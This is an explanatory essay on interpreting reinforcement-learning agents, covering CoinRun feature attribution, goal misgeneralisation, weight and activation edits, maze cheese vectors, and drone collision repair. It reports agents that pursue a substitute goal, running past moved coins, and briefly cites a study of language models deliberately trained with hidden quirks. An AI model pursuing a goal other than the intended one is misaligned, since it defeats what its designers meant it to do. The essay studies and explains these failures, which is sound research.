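Whether a feature is interpretable also depends on the technique used to examine it. In the same layer, the team found a clear coin feature when they looked at real frames but nothing recognisable when they generated images. The hypothesis therefore needs to specify the technique.

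### Evidence from elsewhere

No later study appears to have tested the hypothesis directly in reinforcement learning, either in CoinRun or in another game. Some related experiments give indirect, mixed evidence.

The closest study slightly predates the hypothesis. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach a red ball. Some agents always saw the same scene, while for others the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every step. This kind of randomisation is a standard way to prepare a robot for the real world.

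Generated images worked better here than in CoinRun. In the Fetch arm, which had the simpler task, agents trained without randomisation had plain, colourful filters, many of them red like the ball. Agents trained with randomisation had edge-like detectors in the first layer and patterns resembling the ball against a blue-green surround in the second. Their filter weights also had more spatial structure on average. This supports the idea that visual variety produces more recognisable visual features.

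But the other arm, Jaco, developed structured filters even without randomisation. Jaco had to reach targets in three dimensions instead of on a table top, so the task's demands may have had the same effect as variety, much as the CoinRun team suspected. One of the Jaco agents trained with randomisation had several first-layer filters that looked dead, and second-layer filters that didn't respond to any particular pattern. A filter that is hard to interpret can still matter to the agent. When Dai and colleagues switched off a first-layer filter whose generated image was almost black, the agent's success rate fell from 81% to 72%.

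Randomisation also made the agents depend more on memory. Dai and colleagues replaced each agent's memory contents with constant average values. Among Fetch agents without information about their own joints, this cut success from 98% to 66% in those trained with randomised visuals, but only from 100% to 99% in those trained without them. A saliency map of the current frame doesn't show what the agent remembers, so in this respect the more varied training made the agents harder to explain.

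They also report that randomisation produced more "entangled" representations, meaning that the activations from different visual conditions overlapped more. The network responded more similarly whether or not the lighting had changed, as one would expect from features that generalise. Entanglement in this sense does not mean that one unit mixes several unrelated features, so it need not make the network harder to interpret.

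*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on image classifiers and similar networks, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Each participant saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With real images as examples, people scored about 80% for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differences between networks were too small to matter in practice. Networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than ones with the same architecture trained on 1 million.

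This is evidence against the looser idea that more data always makes a network easier to interpret. It does not refute the diversity hypothesis, because a million photographs may already be diverse enough, and in CoinRun too the ratings stopped rising after 30,000 levels.

The same experiment shows that labels based on top examples can be fragile. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose the new images from the 99th percentile of activations, slightly below the most extreme, people's accuracy dropped sharply. The CoinRun labels also come from the strongest examples, so they may share this weakness.

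Their procedure would suit a repeat of the CoinRun experiment. People who have never seen the value curves could look at patches that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then predict how strongly new patches would activate it. The accuracy of their predictions would measure how consistent the feature is, whether or not its effect on the agent seems sensible.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies language models deliberately trained to have a quirk so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods detect it. Changing how the researchers generated the training data substantially changed how easily the methods found the quirk, even when its strength and the training method stayed the same. An experiment on level diversity would therefore have to compare several ways of generating varied levels, because a result from only one generator might reflect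 a peculiarity of that generator.

### The coin that never moved

CoinRun's generator varies almost everything about a level's layout but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. An agent can therefore collect every coin, and earn the same training reward, either by seeking the coin or by moving right and staying alive.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separated the two possibilities by training agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then testing them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. It differs from a capability failure, in which the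 character dies or gets stuck.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing failures such as ignoring coins, reports that a baseline agent got the randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels. It also notes that an agent may collect a coin in passing without aiming for it. The collection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of what an agent pursues.

Langosco and colleagues dealt with this by making the coin invisible and measuring how often an agent reached the end without getting it. An agent that ignored coins should miss visible ones just as often. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a small effect on where they went. Alternatively, seeing a coin in an odd place may have made them die or get stuck more often, which would also reduce the number of levels they finished without the coin.

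#### A few moved coins go a long way

Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels cut goal misgeneralisation to about a third of its previous rate, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. The original levels were already very diverse in layout, but the coin was always at the end, so they lacked the one kind of diversity that distinguishes the coin from the end of the level.

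A similar experiment in a maze gave a less encouraging result. The agent, a mouse, was trained to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the experimenters instead let the cheese lie anywhere within a region around that corner during training, the agent coped better with cheese elsewhere in the maze as the region grew, but it kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large. These results suggest that two forms of diversity, rare coins in completely different places and frequent cheese in slightly different places, may not be equally effective.

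*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training methods that can make better use of such rare levels. In a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, the designer mixes in a few levels where it is elsewhere. An adversary then chooses the training levels, favouring those where the agent does much worse than it could. An agent that always heads for the corner does badly when the cheese has moved, so the adversary selects those levels more often. Even when the moved cheese stayed within a limited region near the corner, this raised the share of such levels in training and sometimes reduced goal misgeneralisation in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The designer still has to think of including levels with moved cheese.

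### What attribution showed about the moved coin

In the CoinRun team's viewer, coins had their own direction and usually received positive credit, which seemed reassuring. In 2021, four of the researchers behind the moved-coin experiment and another colleague ran the team's published agent on levels with a moved coin. It ignored the coin and went right, as their own agents had.

They then applied the team's attribution tools to such levels. The coin generally no longer received positive credit. The single coin feature was also missing from a new set of features they extracted from these levels. Several of the new features had coins among their strongest examples, but mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of the surroundings. The researchers called this somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer result by following the value output through one episode.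 It rose far more when the right-hand wall was about to come within reach than for the coin.

A member of the CoinRun team agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but raised several problems with the attribution study.

The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which has velocity squares. The levels with moved coins came from the other version, which lacks them, so the frames differed from training in more than the coin's position. The missing squares could have mattered a good deal, since the agent reads its speed from them and the team's coin direction also responds to one of them.

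The study also used the modified levels both to choose the directions and to compute their credits. The old coin direction might simply have received too little credit to stay in the top few. A better comparison would choose the directions on ordinary levels and compute their credits on the modified ones.

Even if that comparison confirmed the loss of credit, the cause could be a drop in either the activation or the average slope, because the credit is the product of the two. The table uses invented numbers.

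| Case | Activation of the coin direction | Average slope | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Moved coin, hardly detected | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Moved coin, detected but hardly used | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

If the network hardly detects a moved coin, the problem lies in the layers up to 2b. If it detects the coin as before but the value output barely changes, the problem lies in the layers after 2b. The member of the CoinRun team expected a mixture of the two. All of these checks were possible because the team had published weights for agents trained on both versions of the game.

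The coins in the new features' top examples were weak evidence as well, for the same reason as the buzzsaws discussed earlier.

#### The value function and the policy disagree

Langosco and colleagues later examined their own agents with simpler tests. They compared the value output on 950 frames from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Gradient saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers relied only on the size of the credits in these maps because the signs were hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

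These results concern the value function, but the policy controls the character's movement. To find out whether both had learned the same substitute for the coin, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the value output peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall. A policy that maximized this value would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the character kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The value function had learned something like "being at the wall is good", while the policy had learned to move right, so even an accurate attribution for the value output could not have revealed the policy's rule.

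### Does a clear coin feature show that the agent seeks coins?

Training on more varied levels does not make an agent easier to interpret, and the CoinRun team's own agent is a counterexample. Its network had a coin feature that influenced the value output on ordinary levels, but the feature did not control where the character went, since the same agent ran past coins that someone had moved.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their investigation suggests that an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, in contrast to the clear coin direction in layer 2b. The two findings come from different agents and may concern different layers, so both could be correct. For instance, an early layer can carry information about the coin that later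 layers discard.

The experiments also suggest a limit to how much varied levels can improve interpretability. CoinRun's training levels varied enough for the network to develop a direction that people recognised as a coin detector. But the coin also marks the end of every ordinary level, so the strongest examples of a feature that means "coin" would look like those of a feature that means "the level ends here". People chose the label "coin", but both descriptions fit the frames equally well. The diversity hypothesis arguably predicts this ambiguity, because training never varied the coin's role in the game.

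An object's appearance can be ambiguous in the same way. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. An analyst who had found a feature for the target in the training mazes could have labelled it "yellow line", and no frame from those mazes would have shown that the colour mattered more than the shape.

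## Can the same analysis be used to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone?

If a CoinRun agent uses the direction labelled "buzzsaw" to avoid buzzsaws, then removing that direction should make the agent run into buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. The CoinRun team tested this by editing their agent's weights by hand. One edit removed the buzzsaw direction, and another removed the direction for enemies moving left.

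### Removing a direction from the weights

Both directions came from the factorised value credits in layer 2b. Such a direction $v$ and the activations $a$ at one position are both lists of 32 numbers, one for each channel. To remove the direction, one subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. Multiplying by a projection matrix does this in one step:

$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v, \qquad P = I - \frac{vv^T}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

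Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged.

Suppose there are only two channels, with $v = (3, 4)$ and activations $a = (5, 5)$. Then $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$ and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pa = (0.8, -0.6)$$

Nothing along $v$ remains, because $3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times (-0.6) = 0$.

The team did not change any activations during play. Instead, they changed the weights of the next layer, 3a, so that it would respond as if someone had projected its input. The filters in that layer cover a grid of 5 by 5 positions, and at each position a 32 by 32 matrix $K$ holds the weights from every input channel to every output channel. The team replaced each $K$ with $PK$. Since $P$ is symmetric,

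$$a^T(PK) = (Pa)^T K$$

so the new weights applied to the old activations give the same result as the old weights applied to the projected activations. For example, a filter that weights our two channels by 1 and 2 originally computes $5 + 10 = 15$. After the edit its weights are −0.32 and 0.24, and it computes −0.4, which is also what the old weights would give for (0.8, −0.6). (There is a pooling step between the two layers, so strictly speaking the edit removes $v$ from the pooled activations.)

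The −0.6 could be a problem because layer 2b never outputs a negative number. The edited layer 3a therefore responds as if it had received an input that never occurred in training, and the agent might play badly because of that strange input rather than because it has lost the buzzsaw feature. This can happen whenever $v$ mixes several channels. If $v$ were a single channel, such as (0, 1), the projection would turn (5, 5) into (5, 0), which layer 2b could easily produce. The CoinRun directions were close to single channels, so each edit did little more than disconnect one channel from the next layer.

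### What the edited agents ran into

The team ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

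Removing the buzzsaw direction made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common. Removing the enemy direction made deaths from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common.

The team had chosen these directions by their effect on the value output. The edits showed that the policy also depends on them, which the value credits could not show.

### Were the edits targeted?

The team concluded that the edits were targeted and had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The buzzsaw edit is consistent with this, since failures from all other causes fell from 36 to 29 in 10,000 levels, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

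The result of the enemy edit is less clear. Deaths from right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 10 between two such counts, so the edit had a measurable effect on these deaths too. The team attributes this to enemies changing direction. The agent may fail to respond to a left-moving enemy that turns round just before the collision, so the death is counted as one from a right-moving enemy.

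This could account for all of the increase. The edit added 453 deaths from left-moving enemies and 85 from right-moving ones, so about one in six of the extra deaths would have to involve an enemy that had turned. Alternatively, the direction may help the agent detect enemies moving either way. Replaying the 97 deaths and checking which way each enemy was moving when the agent should have reacted would distinguish the two explanations. One could also run the edited agent on levels where enemies never turn. Until someone runs these tests, it is safer to say that the edit impaired the agent's handling of moving enemies, mostly those moving left.

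Failure counts are also a coarse measure of what else an edit changes:

- **They are small.** With only 36 other failures to start with, the buzzsaw edit could have added several more per 10,000 levels without anyone noticing.
- **They miss harmless changes.** An agent that hesitates more often, or takes longer to reach the coin, still completes the level.
- **Deaths hide one another.** An agent that dies on a buzzsaw early in a level can no longer die on an enemy further along.

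Counting an agent's actions can reveal side effects that counting its failures does not. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) did this for agents that move along several axes, disabling one group of connected units at a time by setting the group's parameters to −50 and then running 10,000 episodes. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. Reversing the signs of the parameters reduced the return much more, because the agent then moved the wrong way instead of just moving less along that axis. The side effects of an edit therefore depend on both the feature and the method used to disable it.

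They also depend on whether the feature has other uses. Removing the coin direction, for example, might make the agent misjudge its jumps, because that direction also responds to the character's speed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on networks' internal workings, states that editing one target without affecting others requires strong methods for describing what each part of a network does.

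### How much of the buzzsaw response was left?

An agent that could not detect buzzsaws at all would die more often than the edited one did. To estimate how often, the team made the buzzsaws invisible and ran the original agent on another 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws killed it in 32.20% of them. The edit therefore produced

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 39\%$$

of the possible increase. The team briefly tried repeating the procedure to remove more directions, but could not get beyond about 50% without affecting the agent's other abilities.

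The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. It has no connections that skip layers, so all information about a buzzsaw has to pass through layer 2b, and the remaining cues must lie in other directions of that layer. The team's factorisation of the activations supports this, since two of its 16 directions had labels that included buzzsaws.

The 39% is a share of deaths, and the removed direction could carry well over 39% of the information that the agent normally uses. The agent sees a buzzsaw on many frames before reaching it, so a weak signal on a few of them may be enough to make it jump.

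### Channels that follow the cheese

Researchers have also tried the opposite change, making an agent respond to an object that isn't there. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and its input is a picture of the whole maze.

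When the cheese is elsewhere, this mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes part at some square, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. Removing the distance between the cheese and the top right corner lowered accuracy to 76%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese closer to the corner.

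To find out where the network represents the cheese, they looked at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels on a 16 by 16 grid. They moved the cheese around and watched the activations. In 11 channels, the pattern visibly moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is normally at about 0.6 where the cheese is and slightly negative elsewhere. (This layer adds two sets of activations together without setting negative results to zero.)

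A channel that follows the cheese might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze, a method called resampling. If the channels matter only because they give the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

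Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected this choice mainly through the location of the cheese.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. It averages the change in the action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
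|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the 11 channels carried only the location of the cheese, the 0.88% figure should be close to zero, but it is higher than the figures for the random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence, and note that an average can hide a large change at a few important squares. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why a channel that carries only the cheese's location would change the policy when that location stays the same.

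### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 and kept it there while the mouse moved. The activation was in channel 55, at the grid position for a maze square that didn't contain the cheese. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the cheese. But 5.5 is about nine times the channel's normal value at the cheese, so this test shows what the rest of the network *can* do with the channel. The resampling test is better evidence about normal play because it uses activations that real mazes produce.

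They measured success with a normalised path probability. If the shortest path to a target takes $t$ steps, and the policy $\pi$ gives probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the correct action at step $i$, the score is

$$\sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

This is a kind of average probability per step, which makes short and long paths comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels by a smaller amount. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 at each step gives the mouse only a 2.6% chance of walking straight to the target without a wrong move. A score of 0.647 gives 1.3%, so changing all the channels roughly doubles the chance at this length.

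Success varied a lot with the target's location. Mini and colleagues measured how far each square lies from the path between the mouse's starting point at the bottom left and the top right corner, and Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) plot the results. The score was about 0.9 for targets on this path, fell below 0.3 at a distance of 25 steps, and stayed near 0.2 up to 50 steps. But a mouse that tends to go to the corner will score well on the path to it without any intervention, so the ratio of the scores with and without the changed activations is a fairer comparison. This ratio peaked at about 5 for targets near the path and declined with distance, but remained above 1. The intervention therefore made distant targets more likely too, but not enough to steer the mouse there reliably.

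Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these changes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for seeking cheese that they did not find. The CoinRun team drew a similar conclusion about their own agent from the invisible buzzsaws.

### Adding and subtracting activations

Another way to steer the mouse does not require choosing channels. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They call the difference the cheese vector:

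$$c = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{maze without cheese})$$

They then subtracted $c$ from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this must have the same effect as removing the cheese, since $A(\text{with}) - c = A(\text{without})$. The activations are different at every other square, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to work there.

The intervention worked in most mazes. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the corner rose, and the probability of doing anything else hardly changed, so the intervention was fairly selective. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so not just any disturbance would have had the same effect.

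*Adding* the cheese vector had almost no effect. This suggests that the vector does not represent how much the mouse "wants" cheese, since adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more often. A simpler explanation is that it represents the presence of cheese at one location. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, and adding it would repeat information that the network already has. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, which fits this explanation. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour, so the explanation is incomplete.

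The cheese vector applies more narrowly than CoinRun's buzzsaw edit. It contains a separate number for each of the 32,768 activations and hides cheese in one part of the picture. The buzzsaw edit changes weights that the next layer uses at every position, so it applies wherever a buzzsaw appears.

Turner, who supervised the maze study, made a second vector by opening a path to the extreme top right corner of a maze and subtracting the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector drew the mouse further into the corner in many mazes, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away, and Turner could not explain why. At 20 times the normal strength, the mouse's choices stopped making sense. Vectors from very small mazes sometimes led the mouse to odd places in large ones. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Cheese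 vectors also worked on nearly all of the other maze agents that ever went out of their way for cheese.

### Where attribution came in

The two projects reached their interventions by different routes, and only the CoinRun team relied on attribution.

| Step | CoinRun | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the feature | **Attribution:** factorised credits for the value output | Comparing activations as the cheese moved |
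| Deciding what it responds to | Frames that activated it most strongly | Looking at the activations, then resampling them |
| Changing it | Projection in the next layer's weights | Setting, adding or subtracting activations |
| Checking the result | Causes of death in 10,000 levels | Action probabilities and paths through mazes |

The maze researchers found channels 42 and 55 by eye, which was practical because they knew which object to look for and could place it anywhere in the maze. They later used integrated gradients in an exploratory analysis, which suggested that later layers use the two channels differently. Attribution is more useful when nobody knows in advance which of a layer's channels matter or what they might represent.

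### What a successful edit proves

If removing a direction changes a behaviour, the direction was necessary for that behaviour in the situations tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that another feature might compensate for the loss in other situations. The CoinRun result covers randomly generated levels from one generator. In levels with larger or differently coloured buzzsaws, the agent might rely more on its other cues, and the same edit might do less harm.

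A part of the network can matter even if the agent can complete its task without it. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a maze agent and removed the entire contribution of its last convolutional layer. The agent still solved the mazes but took more steps on average, an effect that checking only whether it solved them would have missed. Similarly, in *Interpretability in Action* (2024), disabling one attention head (a component that moves information between time steps) in a Minecraft agent clearly changed the scores for attacking but not how often the agent completed its task.

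An intervention can change behaviour in the expected way through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this in language models. For a simple example in CoinRun, suppose one unit is 1 when a buzzsaw is in view and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it, and the agent detects buzzsaws with other units. Another unit is always 0 in normal play, but the agent would stop jumping if it became negative.

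Suppose someone removes the direction $v = (1, 1)$ from the activations of these two units. With no buzzsaw in view, the activations are (0, 0) and nothing changes. With a buzzsaw in view, the edit changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The second unit's activation is now negative, so the agent runs into the buzzsaw. The edit looks perfectly targeted, but neither unit had any part in how the original agent avoided buzzsaws.

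Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a language model choosing between two names. Setting the activations along this direction to their values for a different sentence reduced the model's preference for the original name by 47%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers should have made no difference, but the reduction fell to 14%. Replacing all the activations in the same place slightly strengthened the preference. For a direction that the model really used, all three interventions reduced the preference by more than 120%, reversing it.

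They also show that subtracting an activation's component along a direction is exactly equivalent to a simple edit of the next weights, so weight edits can produce the same illusion. The CoinRun team used the same algebra. The illusion may explain why, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), researchers could change a fact in a language model by editing layers other than the one where tests had located it.

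The CoinRun edits seem less vulnerable because a direction close to a single channel cannot put much weight on both a unit that has no effect on later layers and a unit that stays at zero. Integrated gradients also assign zero attribution to either kind of unit, so attribution was a useful filter even before the team made any edit. A further check would be to compare the edited agent's action probabilities, frame by frame, with those of the original agent when the buzzsaw is invisible. If the edit works by hiding buzzsaws, both sets of probabilities should shift in the same direction.

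Even an edit with a genuine effect leaves most of the computation unexplained. The buzzsaw edit, for example, does not show how later layers combine a buzzsaw's position with the character's speed to time a jump. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of an agent that plays Sokoban, criticises earlier work on mazes and board games, including the study by Mini and colleagues, for identifying what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned.

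## Can such edits repair an agent, or only impair it?

The CoinRun team's edits made their agent worse in a chosen way, and the maze researchers' edits sent the mouse to a different square. Neither project fixed a fault. The CoinRun team left open whether the same kind of editing could improve an agent.

### Why removing is easier than adding

Removing a detector takes one edit. Projecting out the buzzsaw direction in layer 3a disrupts every later computation that uses it, even if the editor doesn't know what those computations are. Adding a skill is harder because it requires a detector, a connection from it to the right action, and timing that works at different speeds and distances. Editing weights also can't help when the network doesn't receive the information it needs, as when an enemy hid a buzzsaw from the CoinRun agent.

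Removal can still repair an agent that relies on a wrong cue, but only if the agent has also learned to use the right one. The simple Pong agent, for example, estimates the ball's height as 0.9 times the opponent's height plus 0.1 times the ball's. With the ball at 120 and the opponent stopped at 60, its estimate is 66. Deleting the opponent's term changes the estimate to 12, which is further off. A repair would also have to multiply the ball's weight by ten. In a trained network, nobody knows where that weight is, and the network may track the ball too crudely for a larger weight to help.

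### Making a drone react sooner

In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) improved a policy that flies groups of quadrotors (small four-rotor drones). Each drone receives its own state and goal, the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and the distances to nearby obstacles. The policy was already good at avoiding collisions, but Das and colleagues report that further retraining had not eliminated the remaining ones. They changed the policy's activations during flight without changing its weights.

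Their method uses two small networks. One is a classifier that reads 30 activations $Z_t$ from a hidden layer and decides whether a collision is near. It learned this from simulated flights in which every step within 250 steps of a collision was labelled unsafe. The other network, $E$, predicts what the activations will be $m$ steps later. Das and colleagues trained it only on the run-up to collisions, to minimise

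$$\lVert E(Z_{t-n}, \dots, Z_t) - Z_{t+m} \rVert^2$$

with a short history ($n = 3$) and $m = 10$. (If the collision was less than ten steps away, the target was the activations at the collision.) When the classifier raises an alarm, the predicted activations replace the current ones. The policy then reacts as if the crash were ten steps closer, so the drone starts to avoid it sooner.

The test used eight drones in a simulated room with obstacles, and 2,600 starting configurations in which the unedited policy collided at least once.

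| Activations sent to the later layers | Collisions | Runs without a collision | Drones that reached their goal without colliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Predicted by the trained network | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |
| Copied from similar moments before past crashes | 2,678 | 1,307 | 61% |
| Adjusted through sparse-autoencoder features | 2,896 | 1,320 | 62% |
| Compressed and reconstructed by an ordinary autoencoder | 37,749 | 215 | 59% |

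Collisions fell by 90%, but the share of drones that reached their goal without colliding rose by only six percentage points. The collision figure overstates the benefit. The last row has more collisions than the 20,800 drones in the test, so the count must include some drones repeatedly. With the best edit, 583 collisions can involve at most 1,166 drones, yet about 7,500 drones did not succeed. At least 30% of drones therefore avoided collisions but never reached their goal.

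The choice of configurations also favours the edits. The simulator had no randomness, so the unedited policy was certain to collide every time, and almost any change to its behaviour might prevent a crash. The comparison did not include a random change of similar size, which would have measured this effect. Das and colleagues did rerun the same configurations ten times with the usual noise, which gave the unedited policy a chance to avoid colliding too, and the improvement remained. They left out configurations that were already safe, because the classifier is right on 99.3% of safe trajectories and the edit rarely activates there. It would still be useful to know how many new collisions the edit causes in those configurations.

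#### Leave the robot's own motion alone

In the edited layer, one part of the list holds information about the drone itself and a second part holds information about neighbours and obstacles. Das and colleagues obtained the 583 collisions by replacing only the second part. When they replaced the whole list, collisions rose to 67,951 and only 128 runs had none. Editing a later layer, where the two kinds of information are mixed, was worse still. A controller given false values for its own speed or tilt will correct for motion that isn't happening.

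The size of the change also matters. With predictions 30 steps ahead instead of ten, there were 60,547 collisions. When the alarm covered only the last 50 steps before a collision instead of 250, the edits came too late and 1,124 collisions remained.

The two networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total and add less than a millisecond per step, so they run on the drone's own microcontroller. In demonstrations with up to four real drones, the unedited policy hit obstacles and the edited one did not. These flights show that the method runs on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate a collision rate.

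Attribution played no part in this repair. Das and colleagues used recorded collisions to identify the dangerous activations, and they knew from the network's design which part of the layer to change. In a network without such clearly separated parts, attribution might help find the right one. They also tried using the sparse autoencoder's learned features to find the part to change, but this was less effective and very sensitive to the autoencoder's settings. They suspect that some of the features they adjusted also carried information about the drone's own motion.

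The repair worked because the policy could already avoid obstacles and only needed to start avoiding them earlier. The same method could not teach a CoinRun agent to seek coins if its policy had no coin-seeking behaviour to trigger.

### Deleting a concept and training again

A designer can also build the policy from named concepts, so that a person can delete one without searching a hidden layer for it. This design is called a concept bottleneck, because all information must pass through the named concepts before it can affect the action. Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots, which exposed the Pong shortcut, work this way. A person can remove an object, a property such as colour, a relation such as vertical distance, or an action that has no use in the game.

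Removing the opponent from the Pong agent's list of objects repaired the agent. The resulting SCoBot can play both the normal game and a version in which the opponent is invisible. It wins points with steep shots that the opponent finds hard to return, so it doesn't need to see where the opponent is.

Deleting the opponent concept removed the agent's shortcut, but the agent needed new training to learn to follow the ball. When the experimenters hid the opponent from SCoBots that had trained with it, scores fell to about the level of random play, as they did for ordinary deep agents. The agent without the opponent concept has a separate training time (5 hours and 42 minutes, compared with 7 hours and 41 minutes for the full set of concepts), which suggests that Delfosse and colleagues trained it from scratch.

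A neural network can recompute the vertical distance between the two paddles if it still receives both positions, so deleting only the distance may not stop the agent from using it. In a separate test, removing all relations clearly hurt the neural-network versions of these agents in only one of nine games. Deleting the whole opponent object prevents the recomputation, but it also prevents the agent from using the opponent's position legitimately, to aim away from the opponent.

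Delfosse and colleagues also tried adding a reward instead of deleting anything. They gave the Pong agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and observed that it did not rely on the opponent. However, extra rewards can introduce new faults. In a skiing game, they rewarded the agent for being close to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add another reward for speed.

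Attribution was again unnecessary, because a person can read the decision tree directly. The main drawback is that someone must first define the concepts and supply a program that finds the objects. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects from the game's memory. When they simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and slightly misplaced the others, the neural-network versions did noticeably worse in only one game. Their concepts do not yet cover the layout of a maze, which an agent needs in a game like Ms. Pac-Man.

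### Using attribution during training

Some methods use attribution during training. An early example, *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), starts with an agent that learns action values from images. It adds a consistency term to the action-value objective and an extra task in which the agent predicts which pixels an attribution method will rank as most important. The trained agents' attribution maps were concentrated on the relevant objects, while other agents' maps also highlighted the background. These maps are weak evidence of better understanding, because they come from the same attribution method used in training. The paper also measures return in unfamiliar surroundings, which is a better test.

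*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to agents that receive a list of sensor readings. Its actor stores a set of past situations and bases its action in a new situation on the ones that resemble it most. The similarity between situations $s$ and $s'$ is

$$\kappa(s, s') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i (s_i - s'_i)^2\right)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the Shapley credit of input $i$ for the value estimate, or a small positive number if the credit is lower than that. Suppose two situations differ by 1 in a single reading. With a weight of 1, their similarity is 0.61, and with a weight of 0.1 it is 0.95. The actor therefore treats situations as nearly identical if they differ only in readings that have little effect on the value. The critic that estimates the value does not use these weights, so errors in the credits cannot feed straight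 back into the estimates they came from.

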